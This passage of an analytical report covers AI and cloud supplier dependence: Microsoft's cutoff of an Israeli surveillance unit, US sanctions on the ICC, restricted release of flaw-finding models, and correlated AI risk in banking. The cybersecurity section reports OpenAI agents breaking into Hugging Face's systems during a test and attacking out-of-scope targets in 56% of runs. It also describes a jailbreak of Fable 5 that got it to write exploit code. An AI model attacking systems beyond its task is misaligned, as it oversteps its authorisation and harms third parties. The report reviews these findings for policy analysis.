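Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* (2025) reproduces a Guardian report that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, before the investigation had finished. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Amazon and the Israeli military did not comment, so the destination is unconfirmed.

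If this account is right, the recordings had been gone for more than a month when Microsoft disabled the services. Microsoft stopped the unit from using certain storage and AI tools, but it did not delete the archive or end the surveillance. The unit could replace its storage before Microsoft could finish an inquiry, so it did not depend on the company, at least for storage. One source told +972 Magazine that buying its own servers would have been much cheaper than using Azure.

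Moving the data may also make it harder for others to examine. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, which has authority because Microsoft's European headquarters are there. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*, the council accuses the company of facilitating war crimes and obscuring evidence of illegal data processing.

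Israel's justice ministry had already warned in 2022 that lawsuits in Europe could force cloud companies to hand over data or restrict services to Israel. The government had another option in Nimbus, a large cloud contract it awarded to Amazon and Google in 2021. The two companies agreed to build data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, published in May 2026, adds that they are believed to have accepted terms that give the government more freedom in collecting data and make it hard for the companies to cancel. Those terms are not public. When EFF asked both companies how they were keeping their human rights promises, neither gave a substantive answer.

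Globes estimates that by then the defence ministry's computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google. Microsoft was left mainly with desktop software such as Office and Windows, under a contract due for renewal at the end of 2026. The ministry had kept that software even though Israel's finance ministry was pressing it to switch to Google's. Desktop software is harder to replace than storage for phone recordings, because a unit can copy recordings anywhere, while changing programs means retraining the thousands of people who use them every day.

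Microsoft's decision had some value because it put on record that a large cloud company considers this use unacceptable, and it cut off the military's access to some of Microsoft's AI services. The hurried move of the data came earlier, after the Guardian's report. But the decision also gave other governments a reason to prefer suppliers that promise in advance not to withdraw services, so the next company to discover such an archive may have less power to act.

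### The prosecutor's email account

President Trump imposed sanctions on Khan in February 2025. American companies risk penalties if they provide services to someone under such sanctions. PBS's *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (2025) reported that by May, Khan had lost access to his email and banks had frozen his accounts.

Khan's email account stopped working because of a decision in Washington, but reports differ on who cut it off. Court staff quoted in Africanews' *US sanctions on ICC prosecutor cripple tribunal's work* (2025) said that Microsoft had cancelled his address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft denies the allegation, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026). As the customer, the court could have removed Khan itself, perhaps to protect the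 service for everyone else.

The sanctions disrupted much more than email for other officials. The Canadian judge Kimberly Prost lost credit cards issued in Canada and the Netherlands, and began losing access to Amazon and Google services. Her French colleague Nicolas Guillou cannot use any Visa or Mastercard, or place an online order that passes through an American company.

The US government says it is protecting American citizens from a court that the United States never joined. Companies generally have to obey their own country's sanctions, and few people would want Microsoft to choose which ones to follow. Sanctions are therefore harder to negotiate over than a supplier's own terms. Microsoft could invite the Israeli defence ministry to show that it had complied with Microsoft's terms, but it cannot waive a US sanction for a customer, even if it believes the customer's account. The US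 government can also apply the same power to AI models, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals.

This limits what Israel gained by moving data to Amazon and Google. A data centre on Israeli soil is beyond the reach of a Dutch court, and a strict contract may stop the supplier from cancelling. Neither would stop the US government from ordering an American company to end the service.

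### How the court and European governments responded

The court had some warning that its technology was at risk. *Artificial Sanctions* (Thorne, 2025), published in the month of the first sanctions, discussed how they could affect the AI and digital evidence tools that the court uses. The court later paid salaries several months in advance and discussed how it would manage without its bank accounts or office software.

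The International Criminal Court also replaced Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, an open-source suite made in Germany. On September 25, 2026, Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* reported that the court had stopped using Microsoft's software as it prepared for more sanctions. Aliyeva's *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* relayed a report by the Russian news agency TASS, which cited a defence lawyer who said Microsoft had ended the relationship. The Dutch report is more convincing because the court had already chosen a replacement, which gave it good reason to leave on its own.

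On October 9 the US government imposed sanctions on the court as an institution. If the court does not satisfy American concerns within 180 days, US businesses and banks will have to stop dealing with it. Temporary licences allow many ordinary services, including email, web hosting and video calls, to continue until April 2027. Peter Harrell, a sanctions scholar at Georgetown University, thinks the licence for internet services is meant to avoid driving more Europeans away from American technology. If he is right, US officials have noticed that using their leverage weakens it, because customers who fear losing a service start looking for alternatives.

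The court was fortunate to have started early. About 16 months passed between the reports about Khan's email and the report that the court had stopped using Microsoft. An institution that started only when it received 180 days' notice would have had about a third of that time. The ICC has only around 900 employees, so a national ministry would probably need longer.

The risk remains even if the court buys from a European company. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court because it feared US sanctions. Companies outside the United States may need American banks, customers or software more than they need one court. The defence lawyer quoted by TASS doubted that protective measures by the European Union would fully solve this.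 Open-source software helps because the court can keep running its copy if the maker withdraws, but someone still has to supply the machines and the network.

Some European governments have followed the court in adopting openDesk, according to Cybernews. That reduces their reliance on US office software, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft still hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market. *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026) quotes Benjamin Thorne, the legal scholar who wrote the 2025 warning, as saying that the US administration may see the court as an "institutional pilot". When the licences expire in April 2027, the court will learn which of its remaining suppliers, including European ones, are willing to stay.

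## Restricted access to models that find software flaws

A developer can decide who gets access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, to only about 50 organisations. In September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in stages, and at first reserved its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

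### One search, two uses

Most software contains mistakes, and some let an outsider crash a machine, steal data or take control. Whoever finds such a flaw can report it to the software's maintainers or use it to break in. The search is the same either way, so a model that finds flaws for a hospital's security team could also find them for a gang that wants to extort the hospital.

After a flaw is found, maintainers have to confirm it, write a repair (a patch), test it and persuade users to install it. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. A developer that restricts access is trying to give defenders time for this work. If attackers will have an equally good model in *W* months, and defenders need *F* months to find a flaw and get a patch installed, the head start is long enough only if *F* is shorter than *W*.

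According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Maintainers have fixed both. Attackers may also have missed flaws this old, in which case defenders who search first can gain an advantage.

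### What the UK's tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a deliberately weakened system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In cyber ranges, it must carry out an attack with many steps on a simulated network.

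| Test | When AISI reported it | Result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level capture-the-flag challenges | April | 73% solved |
| "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | April | 3 of 10 attempts |
| "The Last Ones", newer version of the model | May | 6 of 10 attempts |
| "Cooling Tower", the second range, newer version of the model | May | 3 of 10 attempts |

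The April figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, and the May figures come from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No earlier model had completed either range. The rise from three to six is fairly weak evidence of progress, because if both versions were equally good, an increase at least that large would still occur by chance almost one time in five.

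The April simulations also had no security staff fighting back and no monitoring to raise an alarm. They show what the model could do to a poorly defended company, but not whether it could do the same to a bank with a team watching its network.

AISI also estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, though two models are too few to tell a new trend from a single jump.

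Security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls it "just not true" that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than its rivals do. The range results do not refute him, because attacking a network is a different task from finding mistakes in code. A more relevant comparison comes from Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. But Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, and Opus 4.6 is an older Anthropic model, not a rival's.

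### Whom Anthropic chose

Anthropic's scheme, Project Glasswing, had eleven launch partners, all American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

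On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including operators of power, water, healthcare and communications systems. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet security requirements, and that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The announcement did not name the new members. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* lists Samsung, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among those reported to have joined.

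It is sensible to ration a scarce model by the number of people at risk, because one repair at Cisco protects every customer that installs it. But this method gives small operators the lowest priority. A water utility that serves 40,000 people could never meet the 100 million threshold, though its customers need water as much as anyone.

Anthropic widened access again in August, mostly without giving new users direct access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers could have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested patches. They could not ask it for anything else, such as a working attack. Security companies were to build the model into their products in the same way. On October 6 Anthropic opened a programme with three levels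 of access for security professionals who apply, and moved Glasswing members into one of them.

### Whom OpenAI chose

In a cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI rejected both unrestricted release of models that find software flaws and a system that limits them to a few selected organisations. By September it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

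Daybreak has two tiers. Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer automatic blocks, for common work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Red adds specialised models for people who have to prove that an attack would work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and requires legal statements about what they will do. In OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% under normal safeguards and 2% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% under Red.

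OpenAI was more cautious with Astra. On September 1 it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that such a model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. At first, only a group of "alpha testers" could use Astra for advanced security work, and Blue members were to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name them, so outsiders cannot check which utilities or companies got access first.

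OpenAI also worried that its agents might attack systems outside their assigned task, even without a malicious user. During an earlier cyber test, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, went after them in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, though OpenAI designed the test itself after it knew what had gone wrong.

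| | Anthropic's Project Glasswing | OpenAI's Daybreak and Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic, working with the US government on later expansions | OpenAI, which has promised Blue to every verified US government body |
| Main criterion | Harm that an attack on the organisation's code could do | Verified identity and authorised defensive work |
| First to get access | Eleven named American organisations and more than 40 others | Unnamed testers, including the US government |
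| Size | About 200 members in June | 2,000 approved for Daybreak by September, far fewer for Astra's advanced uses |
| Countries | More than 15 by June | Subsidies for the United States first, partner countries later |

The subsidies are aimed at the small operators that Anthropic's criterion tends to miss. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion in access, training and support, which OpenAI wants recipients to use within six months. Water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks and maintainers of open-source software have priority. A week later, OpenAI announced an agreement with the General Services Administration that gives every verified federal, state, local or tribal government body in the United States half-price access to Blue until the end of 2028, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026).

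### What defenders found and repaired

By May 22 Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in its update that day that Cloudflare, for example, which helps run many websites, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Anthropic has not published how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed.

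Better data are available for open-source software. On November 2, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) showed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic and these firms had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, including 3,225 without an independent check. Maintainers had patched 629.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched as of May 22. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the reports they already have. The true pace is probably somewhat faster, because Anthropic can miss patches released without a public notice, and recent reports have had little time to result in a notice. But several maintainers, many of them volunteers, have asked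 Anthropic to slow down.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's detailed ledger in September and found 202 fixes, although Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check his figures against the ledger. The figures suggest treating "10,000 serious flaws" as an upper estimate if the partners also relied on Claude's ratings.

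The dashboard's figures also suggest a new risk: a thief could steal Anthropic's list of unreported flaws and use it without access to Mythos. The security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws but sent only 1,862 of them to maintainers. Some of the rest may be duplicates or may have reached maintainers another way, but Anthropic says it is holding many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them.

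OpenAI has published less about repairs. Its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws that together defeat a protection in Google's Chrome browser, and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. They also found more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's core that could let attackers gain extra privileges. In August OpenAI was still working with others to disclose and repair them. After attacks on American water systems, it offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free access and help, and says that teams patched their software without interrupting the water supply.

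### Why the government suspended Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to Glasswing partners. On June 12, the US government issued an order barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both from everyone.

According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the Department of Commerce issued the order. In its statement that day, Anthropic said that the letter cited national security but gave no details, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order was triggered by a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

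Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. If these tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. But the company ran the tests itself, and the government has not published its own account. Officials who learn of a way around the safeguards of a very capable hacking model cannot know within hours how much it lets attackers do. That uncertainty could justify a short pause, but it is a weaker reason for an 18-day one.

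Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. On June 26 the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the controls altogether (Anthropic notice, quoted in Willison, 2026), and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Customers lost Anthropic's best general model for about 18 days, and those who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had no fixed date for its return. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, though they could probably go back to Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. Partners outside the United States waited longest, because on June 30 Anthropic was still discussing their access to Mythos 5 with the government. Since the suspension ended, the new filter has also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

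In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models, warn officials about serious bypasses and provide computing power for government research. It did not say that the government had demanded any of this in return for lifting the order, but losing its main product for 18 days gave the company a strong reason to offer it.

### Who gets protected first

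The argument for restricting access is that a small group is easier to supervise. A developer can vet 200 organisations and monitor how they use a model, but a criminal might steal any additional account, or a dishonest employee might misuse it. Many people without access also benefit. A clinic in Kenya that uses Linux but is not part of Glasswing is safer once the Linux Foundation's members have repaired a flaw in the software, provided the clinic installs the update.

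This benefit does not reach software that only one organisation uses. Suppose two water utilities, one in Ohio and one in Kenya, each control their pumps with code that a local engineer wrote 15 years ago. No partner will scan that code for them. The Ohio utility can apply for OpenAI's subsidy, but the Kenyan one may have to wait until OpenAI extends it to partner countries. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Its 200 members in June were at most about one in a thousand of them.

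Choosing who gets access also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had it from the start, and a rival without it might lose customers for reasons unrelated to its skill. Putting Mythos 5 inside partners' products protects more people, but it sends them to the companies Anthropic picked. OpenAI also decides which companies' work is a good fit for its partner programme.

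Releasing these models broadly with filters, instead of restricting access, can block some of the defenders it should help, because a request to test a network often doesn't show whether the person asking owns it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. Someone has to decide which defenders are genuine, and for now that is mostly the company that sells the model.

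Involving the US government in decisions about access makes them more accountable to American voters but no fairer to anyone else. The clearest example is the return of Mythos 5, when some American organisations regained access first. Governments also hack, so an agency with early access can use the same model to repair its own systems and break into other people's. Exclusive access of this kind could also become a route to political power. An independent body with published criteria and an appeals process would be a better judge than a company or a single government. Anthropic suggested in April that such a body might eventually run this kind of work, but it did not propose giving up its own control over who gets its models.

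### How long the head start lasts

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. That would end the head start between December 2026 and June 2027. The forecast supports Anthropic's call for urgency, but it has partly come true. GPT-5.5 also beat AISI's trend by May, and OpenAI had Astra by September.

Both of those models came from a company that restricts their use, so they did not end the defenders' advantage. An open-weight model would weaken that advantage more, because users can remove the safeguards. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded in Anthropic's June comparison, which shows that such models can already do some routine flaw-finding. The comparison does not show that they can match Mythos Preview, because much weaker models also passed part of the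 test. Anthropic's forecast does not separate open-weight models from others either. How far open-weight models lag on difficult hacking tasks, and therefore *W*, remains uncertain.

Even a generous *W* looks too short for open-source software. If maintainers keep patching about three reported flaws a day, they will have fixed roughly 730 by the start of December and 1,320 by the start of June 2027, out of more than 5,000 they already know about. Organisations that repair their own code are much faster. Anthropic says business customers used an ordinary Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The head start therefore helps most where paid staff can fix what the model finds. Volunteers are limited by the time they have to write repairs, and early access to a better model only partly helps with that.

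The lead from any one model may be brief, but organisations that always get the newest model can stay ahead. If hacking abilities double every 4.7 months, a defender whose model is six months behind has less than half the capability of one with the latest, and a defender 12 months behind has about a sixth. Anthropic's October programme promises its members new models as they appear. Members that build their defences around this access will need Anthropic to keep approving them and the US government to keep allowing their access.

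## Shared AI and cloud suppliers in banking

When several banks rely on the same supplier, a fault at that supplier can affect them all. According to HM Treasury (2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole UK financial system, has monitored this risk since 2017. In 2021 the committee concluded that growing reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability unless regulators supervised those companies more directly. Banks now buy AI models from a similarly small number of suppliers.

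The regulators are concerned about common failures, which hit many institutions at once because they share a supplier, a model or a flaw. A supplier's service can stop for many banks at the same time, or it can keep running but give them the same wrong answer. Customers notice an outage within minutes, but a shared mistake can continue until someone notices the losses.

### How much financial firms share

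In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of 196 UK financial firms. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that outside suppliers provided 39% of the firms' AI systems. Among the systems that firms rated most important, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024.

A few suppliers dominate the markets for cloud services and AI models in UK finance. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) says the three largest cloud companies accounted for 79% of the cloud relationships that firms reported, and the three largest sellers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of the model relationships. Two years earlier, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the top three companies' shares at 73% for cloud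 and 44% for models.

The increase may be smaller or larger than it looks. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that both the respondents and the questions changed between surveys, and that most of the detailed findings come from only 105 firms. Ten firms also accounted for 62% of the most important AI systems, so those results mainly describe a few large institutions. The shares also measure relationships rather than work, so a bank with contracts at three developers has three relationships even if one developer's model does nearly everything.

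Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that OpenAI supplied models to 76% of the financial firms surveyed, Google to 57% and Anthropic to 35%. These figures total 168%, so many firms use more than one developer. As with the Pentagon's suppliers, having a second developer helps in an outage only if the replacement is ready. In the UK survey, firms described many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, which comes close to dependency. Only a minority of those firms had tested a plan for leaving a cloud provider.

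For now, the kind of work banks give to AI limits the damage. Of the firms that completed the full UK survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Most agents make recommendations and a person decides. If the model stops, that person can usually continue the work more slowly, as long as the bank still employs enough people who know how to do it.

### When a supplier stops working

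An ordinary programming error caused the first of the two best-known recent outages, and a fault in a cloud company's address records caused the second. Neither was an AI failure, but both are useful evidence because hosted AI models rely on the same kinds of software and data centres.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that monitors Windows computers for attacks. The update made the software try to read a 21st input when it had received only 20, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing often couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

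On October 20, 2025, two automated programs at AWS interfered with each other while updating the internet address of a database service in Virginia. They left the address blank, so other software could no longer find the database. AWS restored the address in less than three hours, but services that had failed in the meantime took much longer to recover. The payment app Venmo and the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood had problems, as did customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland in the UK.

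| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | AWS, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | About 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate | Thousands of companies that used the Virginia data centres, directly or through another service |
| Duration | Most machines working again within six days | About 15 hours |
| Estimated losses | $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 without Microsoft, including about $1.15 billion at banks | $500 million to $650 million for US companies |

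Both loss estimates come from Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud outages and so has some interest in making them look expensive. Even allowing for that, CrowdStrike's failure seems to have cost far more than AWS's. A likely reason is that AWS could repair its systems centrally, while CrowdStrike's customers had to repair millions of computers in offices, airports and branches.

A hosted AI model is closer to the AWS case. On December 11, 2024, OpenAI installed new monitoring software that overloaded the systems managing its servers. ChatGPT and the service that connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models failed for more than four hours. OpenAI published the cause and duration but not its customers' losses. A bank that used the models to answer customers would have needed staff to take over at once.

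Buying from two AI developers doesn't always protect against outages. On November 18, 2025, a fault at the web company Cloudflare made both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude unavailable to many users. A business that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both because of a company it had no contract with.

A backup also needs enough capacity. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, describes this problem in American payments. Banks and other institutions made more than 54 million transfers through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment network, in the first quarter of 2026. Private alternatives couldn't carry all of that traffic if Fedwire went down. AI suppliers could have the same problem. Suppose forty banks each test a switch from one developer to another, on different days, and every test succeeds. If the first developer then fails,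 all forty will switch to the second within the same hour, a load that none of the tests covered.

An AI service can also get worse without going down. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers with the wrong configuration. Anthropic's tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A bank relying on a model with such faults would still receive an answer to every request, so it would have no obvious reason to switch to its backup.

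### When banks make the same mistake

Suppose two banks each use an AI model to detect fraud, and each misses 5% of fraud patterns. How often both miss the same pattern depends on the correlation between their errors. If *p* is the share that each bank misses and *ρ* is the correlation, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If the errors are independent, *ρ* is zero and 0.25% of patterns get past both banks. If *ρ* is 0.6, the figure is 0.25% + 2.85%, or 3.1%, about twelve times as many. A gang whose scheme has worked at the first bank then has a 62% chance of success at the second, compared with 5% if the errors are independent.

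Neither bank could detect this correlation from its own results, because each would miss 50 out of 1,000 fraud patterns with or without it. Correlation reduces the number of patterns that get past at least one bank from about 98 to 69, but it raises the number that get past both from two or three to 31. Patterns that get past both are more dangerous because a gang can repeat them across the industry and no bank can warn the others.

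Using models from different developers should lower the correlation between their errors, but experiments suggest that it helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public sets of test results and a job-applicant screening task. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models, which a bank is most likely to want, made highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

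The 60% in that experiment covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't measure how often that happened, so it is a different measure from the correlation of 0.6 in the fraud example. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) addresses part of this problem. Two models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on most questions whatever their weaknesses, so the paper introduces a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. It also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and that a model grading another's work tended to favour models similar to itself. A bank that uses a second model to check the first may therefore get too favourable a verdict.

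These experiments can't measure how correlated banks' fraud checks are. Some exam questions have a wrong answer in the key, which makes good models appear to fail together. Banks also add their own data and instructions to the models they buy, and many fraud systems are not language models. On the other hand, criminals adapt in a way exam questions do not, by looking for whatever a widely used system misses and doing more of it.

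Similar decisions can also reinforce one another in financial markets. If many firms' models read the same news and recommend selling the same bonds, the price falls, which can lead other models to recommend selling too. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is testing whether such herding could make a sell-off worse. The immediate danger is probably modest, because fewer than 10% of firms in the UK survey used agents to carry out trades or planned to, although human traders can also herd if they all follow the same AI advice.

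Regulators are exposed to some of the same errors. The Cambridge researchers found that 48% of the regulators they surveyed used OpenAI's models. A supervisor who uses a model to look for problems in a bank's reports may miss the ones that the bank missed when using the same model.

### What supervisors know and can do

In a November 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of major economies, listed reliance on a few suppliers and correlated market behaviour among the main dangers of AI. In October 2025 it suggested indicators for tracking these dangers, such as how critical an AI service is to a bank and how easily the bank could replace it. It also found that most authorities were at an early stage of tracking them and lacked comparable data. The FSB can recommend such measures but has no power to impose them on banks or suppliers.

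The European Union has more direct powers under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the EU's three financial supervisors first collected data from these registers to decide which suppliers were critical. In November 2025 they named 19 companies as critical, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025).

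EU supervisors can now inspect these companies' premises and assess their risks every year. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the EU-level staff at about 30, or fewer than two people for each company, though national authorities also contribute to the inspection teams. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third Party Providers* (2025) argues that some companies left off the list could meet the criteria, and mentions an outage on the day the list appeared, which was also the day of the Cloudflare fault. Supervisors may still be able to examine such companies if they are subcontractors of those on the list.

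In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them together. The first, in July 2026, were AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury had found that two-thirds of UK firms relied on these four, according to The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle 'critical'* (2026). The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says regulators can demand information from a supplier, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for it. The suppliers must also run resilience tests and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor.

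On November 17 the Treasury designated five more companies as critical third parties, including BlackRock, Bloomberg and the payments firm Form3 (Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The nine companies now designated do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, and neither was on the EU's 2025 list. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but the UK designated their cloud businesses.

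Supervising the cloud companies covers part of the AI risk. A bank that uses Claude through AWS relies on a supervised company to keep the service running, while a bank that buys directly from Anthropic has an unsupervised company between it and the cloud provider. Neither bank gets much protection from mistakes that many banks make at once because they use the same model. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says oversight is limited to the resilience of the services. A model could therefore pass a resilience test by answering every request on time, even if it missed the same fraud at thirty banks.

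In April the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime by the end of 2026. The committee had also accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened, but the Bank's deputy governor rejected this in a letter (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

The Treasury has a reasonable case for not designating an AI developer yet. It can designate a supplier only if disruption there could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and a developer whose model drafts summaries for bank staff is unlikely to meet that standard. But five years passed between the Financial Policy Committee's warning about cloud companies and the first designations. If designating AI developers takes as long, banks may have handed much more important work to AI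 models by then. Regulators could start collecting information from developers before deciding whether any of them is critical.

Until then, regulators rely on the banks, which often rely on the suppliers. For their most important bought-in AI systems, 81% of firms in the UK survey depended on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Only 24% reported a deep technical understanding of such systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA expects firms to keep fallbacks and to know how far they rely on a single model. The FCA also wants them to report significant AI failures and near misses. Such reports might be the first good evidence of correlated errors, because twelve reports of the same missed fraud in a week would point to a shared cause.

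### Whether a large supplier is still the safer choice

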